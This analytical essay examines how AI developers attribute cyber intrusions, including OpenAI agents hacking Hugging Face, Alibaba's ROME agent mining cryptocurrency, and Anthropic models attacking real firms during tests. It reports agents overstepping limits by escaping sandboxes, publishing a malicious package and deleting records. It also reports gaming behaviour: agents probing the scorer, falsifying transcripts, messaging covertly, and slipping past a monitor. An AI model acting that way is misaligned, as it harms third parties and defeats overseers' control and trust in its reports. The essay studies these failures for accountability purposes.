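The decision rule from earlier treats naming a state only as a way to reduce a loss, but naming one can also bring a benefit. Suppose a developer has caught some hackers and must choose between blaming a state and blaming "an unidentified group". Let V be the extra benefit of naming the state, in attention, sales or political influence. With q (the probability that the state was responsible), p (the chance of exposure) and X (the added loss from it) as before, naming the state pays when

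V > (1 − q)pX.

Suppose V is 30 and X is 150. If p is 0.1, the right-hand side is at most 15, so the developer gains by naming the state however weak the evidence is. If p is 0.5, it gains only when q is above 0.6. Publishing indicators that others can check raises p and gives readers a reason to believe that the developer is confident. Without those indicators, readers can't tell strong private evidence from a guess. The numbers are invented and don't reflect how sure Anthropic was, but the example shows that a developer can be tempted to overstate a state's role even when its own model has done nothing wrong.

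Anthropic does not attribute all misuse of Claude to China or other states. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), which Anthropic published three months before the GTG-1002 report, describes a large extortion operation, a criminal selling ransomware, and a North Korean employment scheme. The 2026 report describes two people who used Claude to find more than a dozen possible unknown software flaws in a month. It identifies them as undergraduates at a Chinese university, although Anthropic could easily have hinted that a government was behind them.

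Anthropic's choice of cases may give a distorted picture. The company said that the cases in its 2026 report were not typical misuse. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned, and GTG-1002 got the maximum risk score of 100, while the average was 46.8. If a developer mostly publicises its most dramatic cases, readers may overestimate how much misuse comes from spies, even when every description is accurate.

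### Whether this was blame-shifting

The GTG-1002 case is poor evidence that developers blame states to hide their models' misbehaviour. Nothing published suggests that Claude attacked anyone without human direction, so there is no known misbehaviour of that kind that Anthropic could have been hiding. Anthropic also stressed Claude's independence so strongly that critics accused it of exaggerating, whereas a developer hiding a rogue model would want to emphasise the human operators' role.

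The word "autonomous" can obscure who directed the attack. Claude chose many of the steps, but according to Anthropic, people chose the goal and the targets. The share of work an agent does can't settle whether a human directed the harm, because an agent could do 99% of the work in an attack while following orders, or 10% in an attack it started itself.

The case fits selective emphasis, but only loosely. Anthropic wrote that the hackers had "manipulated" Claude, which draws attention to their cunning, and said less about its own part. It reported that the sustained nature of the attack "eventually" triggered detection, but not how long the group had been active by then, how it had got its accounts or whether anyone had missed earlier warnings. Those omissions concern possible negligence, which can't be judged from the attackers' identity, as Microsoft's case showed. But Anthropic admitted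 that its safeguards had failed, and a company may have good security reasons not to explain exactly how it catches people.

### Telling direction from autonomy in a future case

The next dispute may be less clear, like the invented ministry case. The developer's records should contain most of the information needed to resolve it, but other people may have some of it.

| Question | A person directed the attack | The model acted alone | Who else may have evidence |
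|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the target first appear? | In someone's instructions | In the model's reasoning or actions, after a task that didn't call for an attack | Whoever gave the task |
| What happened before each serious step? | The agent waited for approval, or had it in advance | The agent continued without permission | The victim, whose logs may show pauses |
| Where did the stolen data go? | To a machine that the operator controlled | Nowhere, or wherever the agent's task needed it | The victim and hosting companies |
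| Whose account was it? | A customer who wanted the attack | The developer's testers, or a customer with a harmless task | Payment companies and the customer |

None of these clues is decisive alone. A spy can give vague instructions so that the model appears to have chosen the target, and an agent that starts on a legitimate task may send data to its user's machine without being asked to steal it. If a person orders one break-in and the agent carries out three, both explanations are partly true.

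Evidence from the attackers' machines is especially useful because the developer doesn't control it. The servers that Hunt.io found, 13 of them in Hong Kong, held victims' source code, attack scripts and the operators' logs. These files made it possible to establish, without relying on Anthropic's word, that people were using Claude Code for the attacks.

Even a complete set of prompts might not identify the operators' employer. To do that, investigators need evidence of orders, payments or communications between the operators and a government, or technical links to earlier operations that other companies and agencies can confirm. A developer with only the prompts could therefore honestly say that a person directed its model, but that it doesn't know who that person worked for.

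## Alibaba and OpenAI: intrusions traced to the developer's own agents

A developer's records can also show that no outsider directed an intrusion. In one case at Alibaba and another at OpenAI, staff investigated what looked like an ordinary security problem and found that their own agents had caused it. Both companies said so publicly, and neither blamed a hacker or a foreign government, although Alibaba's engineers at first considered an outside attacker.

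### Alibaba's firewall alarms

ROME is an AI agent that Alibaba's engineers built for long programming tasks. They trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, which criminals often run on hijacked servers.

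*Let It Flow* (2025), the engineers' technical paper on ROME, says they "initially treated this as a conventional security incident", suspecting either badly configured network controls or a break-in from outside. That was a sensible first guess, but if they had announced a break-in without investigating further, they would have blamed a hacker who didn't exist.

The alarms recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The engineers compared the alarm times with their monitoring data and the training traces, which record each step the agent took. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code, and the model's logs showed that the agent had started the actions that produced it. No one had prompted the agent to mine or to open the connection it made to an outside address in one episode, and its tasks required neither. An investigator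 with only the firewall's records would have known that the traffic came from the training servers, but not what had started it.

This is good evidence that the agent was responsible, but the engineers' explanation of why it acted is weaker. They called the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of using tools under reinforcement learning, which suggests that it served the agent's training goal, but it is hard to see how mining would raise a score on a programming task. Something the agent read while working, such as a file in a public code repository, might have contained instructions to mine. The engineers later built traps of this kind to train safer behaviour, but their account of the incident doesn't rule one out. If so, an outsider would deserve some of the blame.

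The case is weak evidence of how developers behave under pressure, because Alibaba had very little to lose by admitting what happened. The engineers reported no harm to any other company. They described the incident in a few paragraphs of a long paper about how well their system trains agents, just before explaining the safety data they had created in response. They gave no date and didn't say how many runs it affected or who owned the outside address. Hardly anyone could have contradicted them if they had blamed a hacker or left the episode out, so they still deserve some credit for reporting it.

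### From Hugging Face's disclosure to OpenAI's admission

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, and Hugging Face found out before OpenAI did. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and the other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and kept for internal use. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, but some of them had internet access from 8 July.

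Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous agent system had driven the attack "end to end", but that the company did not know which model the system used. The attacker might have bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model, or used a freely downloadable model without any. Hugging Face had hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. The disclosure named no country or company. Klonick's *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) reports that the sophistication of the attack made Hugging Face suspect one of the leading AI developers, but the disclosure didn't mention this.

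OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents in the attack on Hugging Face. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alarm led OpenAI staff to investigate agents attacking the company's own research network, but nobody yet connected the two events. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside company, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1" in its technical report on the incident.

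OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response to the attack, and that its investigators had also found the same Organization 1 account and a hostname (a machine's network name) belonging to OpenAI. This was how OpenAI found out that it was responsible, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). The public still didn't know whose agent it was. On the same day, Axios reported Hugging Face's claim that an agent had carried out the intrusion from start to finish (*Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, 2026).

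OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, one day after making the connection. Microsoft and the FCC took far longer to correct their explanations. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the activity on its own network, but readers could easily have concluded that OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack without help. Yahoo's 2016 reference to "a recent investigation" was similarly misleading. However, OpenAI also credited Hugging Face in the announcement with detecting and stopping the attack on its own systems.

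Hugging Face could document much of the attack from evidence that OpenAI didn't control. It had more than 17,000 recorded events when it first disclosed the attack. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its later technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered these actions from the agents' logs on a code sandbox that they had been using. Although it was the victim, Hugging Face agreed with OpenAI that the attack was not deliberate sabotage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

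### What the August reports added

On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had requested the outside analysis and limited it to the days around the attack.

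Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The investigators also revised the explanation of why the agents attacked. OpenAI had said in July that its models were trying to get the solutions to the test, and Hugging Face believed the same. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scoring program worked. Flaws in the benchmark had made some tasks impossible, and agents given those tasks looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. OpenAI was right that its own agents were responsible, but its explanation of their reason was probably wrong, or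 at least incomplete. This looks like an honest mistake, because OpenAI had no obvious motive to prefer the first explanation.

TechCentral.ie's *Agentic AI* had good reason to be cautious about the July explanation. It saw no particular reason to doubt OpenAI, but noted that the claim about the agents' motive came from an interested party and was harder to check than the rest. The newer explanation is also a judgment. To read about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

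A developer's records may not settle a dispute, because its agents may have altered them. Some of OpenAI's agents had researched how to alter the transcripts of their own activity, because they wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had solved their tasks. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained falsified passages. The falsification they saw was all small in scale and didn't stop them from working out what had happened. But in another case, a developer might honestly misread such records, or might call them unreliable because they implicated its model. Logs from the victim would then be especially valuable, since the developer's agents are less likely to have altered them.

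OpenAI's own report also contained strong evidence of negligence. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report shows that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to agents misusing an internal service during an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the same service. OpenAI took the service offline, changed it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet the next day.

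OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for handling incidents hadn't understood the significance of the agents' communication at the time. It conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI traced the behaviour back to May and considered it a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developer intends) as much as of security. OpenAI's shorter statement from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), described the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The explanation that blamed OpenAI's own models and the one that blamed its negligence were therefore both correct, and by late August OpenAI had accepted much of both.

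### If OpenAI had blamed a state or kept quiet

Nothing published suggests that anyone at OpenAI considered lying or staying silent. What follows is inference about how those choices might have turned out.

The simplest false story OpenAI could have told was that foreign intelligence officers had opened customer accounts and directed its models to attack Hugging Face. Many people would have found this believable, because Anthropic had reported something similar eight months earlier and Hugging Face had said publicly that the attacker might have used a commercial model. But telling it would have been a large risk for OpenAI, because several other organisations held evidence against it.

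| Who held evidence | What they had | What it could have revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face and its forensic specialists | More than 17,000 recorded events, the stolen credentials and OpenAI's hostname | A link to OpenAI's internal systems, and an odd interest in material for testing AI models |
| Organization 1 | The account where the agents stored files | Files connecting OpenAI's network to Hugging Face's |
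| Modal, a hosting company, and one of its customers | An application that the agents used during the attack | Possibly, which machines had connected to it |
| JFrog, which makes software that OpenAI used in its research network | OpenAI's reports of flaws in that software, beginning on 6 July | That OpenAI had known of unusual activity before the attack |
| Law enforcement | Hugging Face's report, and legal power to demand more | Potentially all of the above, and OpenAI's own logs |
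| OpenAI's staff and outside advisers | Prompts, transcripts and alerts going back to May | That no human had directed the attack |

The last group had the best evidence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents never copied themselves to other computers, so OpenAI's own machines ran the models throughout and held the fullest records. JFrog's evidence was much weaker. Willison (2026) noted that JFrog publicly credited OpenAI with discovering eight software flaws, but a company can discover such flaws for ordinary reasons.

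The story about customer accounts would probably have lasted between a few days and three weeks. Hugging Face already had the name of a machine involved in the attack on 20 July, and it published a detailed timeline about a week later. The machine was in OpenAI's internal research network, which an ordinary customer's attack shouldn't involve, so a technically competent reader of those records would have asked why a spy was working from inside OpenAI.

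OpenAI could have claimed that foreign hackers had broken into its network and launched the attack from there. This story fits the hostname and might have lasted for months, because outsiders would have needed OpenAI's logs to disprove it. But OpenAI would have been telling its customers and the US government that a foreign power had controlled machines in the network where it tested its most capable models, and the FBI would have wanted to examine those machines. For this story, L_S (the loss when people believe that a state was responsible) could well have exceeded L_A (the loss from admitting that the model acted alone).

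Either story would also have required many employees to stay silent. OpenAI has said that teams from across the company worked on the response. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that within about a week of OpenAI's admission, three people familiar with the matter had told Reuters about notes an OpenAI agent had apparently left for future versions of itself. People willing to talk about those notes might have been even more willing to expose an invented foreign attack.

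On the numbers used earlier, a false accusation has a lower expected loss than admitting the truth only if the chance of exposure is below 0.2. A reasonable guess for this case is at least 0.8, which makes the expected loss from lying at least 40 + 0.8 × 300 = 280, compared with 100 for admitting the truth. We would expect an honest company to admit the truth, as OpenAI did, but a dishonest company that understood its position would probably have done the same. OpenAI's admission is therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do if the victim had kept no logs.

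Saying nothing would have been safer for OpenAI than lying. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, Hugging Face had not publicly connected OpenAI's hostname with OpenAI's models. It may have been checking privately, or it may not have understood what the hostname meant. OpenAI might have been able to stay silent for a few weeks, until Hugging Face or the police asked about the hostname, and could then have said that it was still investigating. Meanwhile, people might have blamed whichever criminal gang or government they already suspected.

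The law may not have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. Arnold and Llerena explain that the incident-reporting laws passed by California, New York and Illinois cover four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm such as injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The August finding about falsified transcripts makes it easier to argue that they deceived OpenAI, but people still dispute whether the incident showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest condition to meet.

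### Whether "rogue AI" is the convenient explanation

Some of OpenAI's critics think it had no need to blame a foreign actor, because its own explanation was already flattering. Klonick, a law professor, argues that OpenAI attributed its failure to how capable and determined its models were, rather than to negligence or a badly built sandbox. "The apology doubles as an advertisement," she wrote. She noted that OpenAI was about to sell shares to the public and had enrolled Hugging Face in a programme that gives security teams special access to its models.

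Klonick worries most about how legislators will respond. The day after OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to report safety incidents and be able to shut their systems down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Klonick thinks a kill switch addresses the danger of a machine that is too powerful but neglects the people who tested it carelessly. She would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how developers contain their models, security standards for internal tests, and liability for harm to third parties.

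Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident. She called it a "convenient framing" to credit the models with autonomy or intent that they don't have. Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, makes a similar complaint about how people describe AI failures in general. He argues that if the public thinks agents act autonomously, their developers seem less responsible. He borrows the phrase "accountability laundering" from the AI researcher Kate Crawford, who was describing how designers, customers and users can each blame somebody else. Cybernetic Forests' *The System From Nowhere* likewise argues that talk of AI as a spontaneous force hides the companies behind it.

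The August reports support much of the charge of negligence. In July, OpenAI had called its testing environment "highly isolated" and the incident "unprecedented", without mentioning that its staff had twice found agents misusing the same internal service in the two weeks before the attack. That looks like selective emphasis. But if "rogue AI" was a cover story, OpenAI itself did much to expose it. It said in July that it had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and a month later it published most of the evidence that critics now use against it.

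A gap in the sandbox explains how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked another company, so the critics are less convincing when they suggest that negligence explains everything. Wijk and colleagues found agents that recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks, and then joined in. One can object to the word "autonomy", but no person chose Hugging Face as a target. A security practitioner writing at rud.is, who warned that OpenAI had "every incentive to shape" its account, has seen agents of his own break into systems without being told to, though on a smaller scale. He blames himself for leaving them with loose restrictions, but still regards the behaviour as a real property of the models.

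He also asks whether "the model did it" could protect the people who set up such a test. In California civil cases, AB 316 prevents developers from using their model's autonomy as a defence. The question remains open under criminal computer-fraud laws, which legislators wrote with human offenders in mind.

Klonick herself rejects a cruder version of the marketing theory, that OpenAI staged or invented the attack. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, calls it "ridiculous", because OpenAI lost control of its models, failed to notice for days and harmed a business partner that had involved the police. Newton disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI that also has an interest in how people see AI risk, but his argument doesn't depend on trusting him, since Hugging Face's records confirm that the attack took place. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, also dismisses the idea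 of a publicity stunt, and worries that people who consider independent action by AI impossible now respond to evidence of it by assuming that everyone is lying.

Newton also responds to Klonick's more moderate claim, doubting that looking capable is worth the damage of having a model that can't be controlled and might attack other companies. OpenAI did suffer damage. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model, and outsiders asked whether its own safety rules required it to halt development of models this capable. Jake Williams, a security expert whom Klonick quotes, asked why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again.

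But those were mostly consequences of the incident, and OpenAI would have faced them however it described what happened. Even after Hugging Face had the evidence, OpenAI could choose whether to emphasise its models' skill or its staff's mistakes. Newton's reply shows that OpenAI wouldn't have wanted the attack, but OpenAI may still have benefited from how it described the attack afterwards.

To take an invented example, suppose that a developer would lose 120 by admitting negligence and 100 by admitting that its model acted alone, as before. If the second explanation also impresses customers and investors enough to recover 25, the net loss is 75, and the developer is 45 better off than if it admitted negligence. Blaming a state would lose it only 40 if everyone believed the claim, but with a 0.8 chance of exposure the expected loss is 280. The developer therefore does best by stressing the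 model's abilities and saying as little as possible about its staff.

Developers therefore do not always prefer to blame an outsider. They have a more general incentive to shift blame away from their own people, and blaming a model that seems to act on its own can do this almost as well as blaming a foreign spy. A developer can also want to look capable while accusing a state, as Anthropic may have in its 2025 report.

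## First accounts that were later corrected: Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI's critics complained that its account of the attack on Hugging Face gave its models too much credit and understated its engineers' responsibility. Anthropic made nearly the opposite mistake when it found that its own models had broken into other organisations. It first blamed mainly human error in setting up the tests, but six weeks later it conceded that the models were more at fault than it had said. OpenAI has also revised its disclosures, mostly because they were incomplete.

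### Break-ins that the victims had not noticed

Two days after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and it found three incidents within a day. It began notifying the victims on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had detected a break-in.

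All three incidents began with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, the outside partner mentioned in Anthropic's later share filing, supplied the exercises. A misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had left the models with internet access, although the models had been told they had none.

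Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, so it found a real company with the same name online and attacked it in four runs. The model got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic did not mention in July that the model had also deleted records, but added this in September.

Claude Mythos 5 found instructions for a fictional company's new staff to install a Python package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name to publish on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Opening a PyPI account required an email address, and getting one required a phone number, which the model tried and failed to get money for. It eventually found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked, and published the package. Fifteen real systems installed it in the hour or so before PyPI removed it, and the model used credentials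 from one of them to get into a security company's database.

An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic could probably have kept this quiet for some time. Its staff and Irregular knew, but the victims it had reached did not, and nobody was asking. The decision to publish counts in its favour, whatever one thinks of the accompanying explanation.

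### From a faulty set-up to a faulty model

Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that gives a model its task in a test, connects it to its tools and records what it does. A harness failure is a mistake by the people who set up the test, while an alignment failure is a fault in the model's behaviour. Anthropic admitted that no sharp line separates the two. It argued that the models had good reason to think real systems were part of the exercise, because their instructions ruled out internet access.

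Anthropic had chosen to blame its own negligence rather than its model. Admitting negligence invites lawsuits, but, as in the ministry case, a gap in a sandbox is easier to fix than a model, and Anthropic's customers use Claude, not its test harness. The July report also compared the incidents with OpenAI's on four points, all favourable to Anthropic, including that its newest model had stopped on its own.

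Some of the evidence in that report didn't fit its conclusion. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real but kept attacking. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then returned to the view that the internet was simulated, partly because the machines showed a date in 2026. Forkast, a news site, soon pointed out that the models' behaviour complicated Anthropic's explanation.

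On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* still described an operational failure but added two alignment problems. In the full assessment, published on 9 September, Anthropic said it now thought Claude's reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as a simulation. It regretted making such strong claims about what the model believed when its only evidence was what the model had written. The two faults it identified were biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

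Several experiments supported the new explanation. The investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding history. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1%, described 72% as part of the simulation, and ignored the question for the rest.

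The investigators also reran the model from several points with altered evidence. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, they added signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox anyway stayed at about 45%. If it had attacked only because it mistakenly thought its target wasn't real, stronger evidence should have stopped it more often.

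The July explanation was still partly right. Mythos 5 had published the package despite strong evidence that the host was on the public internet. When the investigators inserted a line saying so outright, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so.

Anthropic also tested the most reassuring fact in its July report, that the research model had stopped by itself. When Anthropic reran the session from earlier points, the model kept attacking in most runs, so it may have stopped by chance. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so the figures may not predict their behavior on a real network.

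Anthropic's experiments have other weaknesses. Its investigators used AI models to classify most of the answers, and they couldn't find a single root cause in Mythos 5's training. They also found that some of Anthropic's newer monitoring software would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's repeated claims to be in a simulation, as the company had in July.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still treats the incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain, because the same partner built all the tests. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. But models with the same false instructions and the same open connection behaved differently from one another once they were online, so the set-up can't fully explain the incidents.

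Nobody has disputed which models did it. Lemieux and Abouzeid rate confidence as high in that attribution but only medium in the revised explanation.

Much of the change came about because Anthropic published its first report only a week after it began looking, before the reruns were finished. But in July it could have described the incidents and said that it did not yet know how far the models were to blame. Instead it accepted the models' own reasoning as proof of an innocent mistake, which protected its product. This looks like the good-faith bias described at the start, in which investigators demand less proof for the convenient answer.

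Anthropic corrected itself without waiting for outside findings, and it published a transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could check its analysis. It had also agreed to give METR wide access to its records and staff for an independent investigation. That investigation might soon have disproved a flattering explanation, so the correction is weaker evidence of candour than it would have been from a company that expected no outside scrutiny.

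### The incident that the first search missed

In July Anthropic said its earliest incident dated from April, but it later found one from January involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had checked the 141,006 runs that an AI-assisted search identified as ones that might have had internet access, but the search had missed a set of runs with access. Staff discovered the omission in August while collecting records for METR.

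ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that, during the exercise, the model accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable and the task impossible. The model detected this and tried to abort, but a fault in the harness made the command fail. It then carried out the break-in that Anthropic later described in its share filing, stopping only when it reached its token limit.

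This incident supports both of Anthropic's explanations. The harness trapped the model in an impossible task, and the model responded by attacking an uninvolved third party. It may have been reasonable for the model to force its way out of the task, but being trapped did not justify that attack.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, more than 3,000 times as many as before. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million records. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This result does not rule out milder cases, and it comes from a review in which Claude was checking for its own misconduct.

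Haste best explains the missed incident. Anthropic said it had relied on the AI-assisted search because there were so many records and it wanted to disclose quickly. It gained little by leaving out this fourth incident, which it did not consider more severe than the three it had already published. Anthropic found the error while preparing for METR's review, before METR had found anything.

### What OpenAI's agents did before July

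The attack that OpenAI admitted in July lasted only a few days. An independent investigation later found that OpenAI's agents had been testing Hugging Face for weaknesses since 13 May, about eight weeks before they broke in. Such testing can resemble the automated traffic that reaches any large website, so OpenAI could easily have overlooked it at first. It had less excuse for overlooking its agents' behaviour in general. Lemieux and Abouzeid recount that an internal team noticed problems as early as late May, but that raising them did not produce an adequate response.

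Outsiders also found activity that OpenAI had not described. ITPro cites a Reuters report, based on the work of six independent investigators, that OpenAI's agents had used ten more websites, including a high-school teacher's chemistry site, to leave messages for one another. The agents had apparently not hacked these sites, and the messages were closer to spam.

OpenAI told ITPro that its review was continuing, that it was addressing the most serious effects on other organisations first, and that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack. It also said the AI community had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour. These are reasonable explanations for not announcing every stray wiki message within weeks.

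They work less well for the intrusion involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's agents gained access on 18 June. OpenAI knew about it in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion and at least ten days after finding out. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports California's allegation that the company's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites that month.

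OpenAI may have needed some of that time to find out what its agents had reached. But victims need an early warning so they can change passwords and look for damage, and a developer can warn them before it finishes investigating. Anthropic started notifying its victims three days after identifying the incidents. OpenAI had admitted the Hugging Face attack within a day of making the connection, when the victim already had evidence against it. A company also doesn't need an industry standard to tell a government that its agents have been inside a government system. Self-interest is a more plausible explanation for this delay than for the other gaps, though the timing alone can't prove it.

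The delay also created a risk of blaming the wrong party. If Australian officials had noticed the access before September, they would have had to guess who was responsible, and a foreign intelligence service would have been an obvious suspect.

OpenAI gave evidence to an Australian parliamentary hearing in October, at least three weeks after it informed the government. Misleading a parliamentary committee can be contempt of Parliament, so a witness has more to lose from a convenient omission than a spokesperson answering a journalist does.

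### California's complaint and the count of incidents

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing dangerous models without enough protection, and misled people about how safe its testing was. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit, according to the complaint's figures in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

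No court has tested these allegations. The state makes them "based on information and belief", a standard legal phrase for what a party believes but doesn't claim to know first-hand. Bonta also has a reason to stress the number. He wants the court to declare OpenAI's testing a public nuisance, and a long series of incidents supports that better than problems confined to one week in July.

If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, more than 50 cases were unknown to the public. These were not necessarily attacks, since an agent that escapes its sandbox and reads a web page is out of control in a sense but may have harmed nobody. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI has disclosed little beyond the total, so outsiders can't tell how many of the cases were serious.

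The total also depends on the unit counted. Anthropic's four incidents took place in seven runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company four times, so a developer could honestly report either four or seven incidents for the same events. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents, but everyone counts it as one incident. Agents also sometimes conceal what they have done, so any early count is likely to be too low.

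The lack of a reporting standard could therefore explain much of the gap between 27 and 80. It can't explain the other part of Bonta's accusation, that OpenAI withheld details that investigators had demanded, because a subpoena states what a company has to hand over. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with some public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A company can object that a subpoena is too broad or covers privileged material, and OpenAI may have had such objections.

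OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem since July. He cited the technical and independent reports it had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions or goals. He also said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI developer had identified, and that the company would keep working constructively with Bonta's office.

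That reply has some merit, since Anthropic has disclosed break-ins of its own. But the statements quoted by NPR and Associated Press do not dispute the figure of 80 or explain how OpenAI arrived at it. Other companies' incidents are also irrelevant to whether OpenAI told the public about its own.

Bonta objects to OpenAI's explanation as well as its count. The complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the July attack entirely foreseeable, given how OpenAI tested its models. At a press conference, he said that OpenAI was responsible and rejected shifting the blame to machines. AB 316 already rules out that defence in court, so he was mainly disputing the public account of the attack.

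One of his examples came after OpenAI promised to improve. According to IBTimes UK's report on the complaint, an agent escaped its sandbox during training on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until staff intervened. If that is accurate, OpenAI was by then much quicker at detecting such behaviour than at stopping it.

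The state is seeking $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation it can prove. If a court counted one violation per incident, the two entities would owe only $400,000 in total for 80 incidents. A court could count differently, for example by the number of people misled, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. But Bonta is also seeking an order on how OpenAI develops and tests its models, which could matter far more to the company than a fine per incident. Such an order would also give OpenAI a stronger reason than the penalties do to keep the number of incidents it acknowledges low.

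### Why silence can beat a false accusation

None of these accounts blamed a foreign state. Anthropic arguably could have, since criminals and government hackers also plant malicious packages on PyPI, but it identified its own model and notified PyPI. If Anthropic was biased, the bias appeared in how it divided the fault between its model and its test set-up. The doubts about OpenAI concern what it counted and when it told people.

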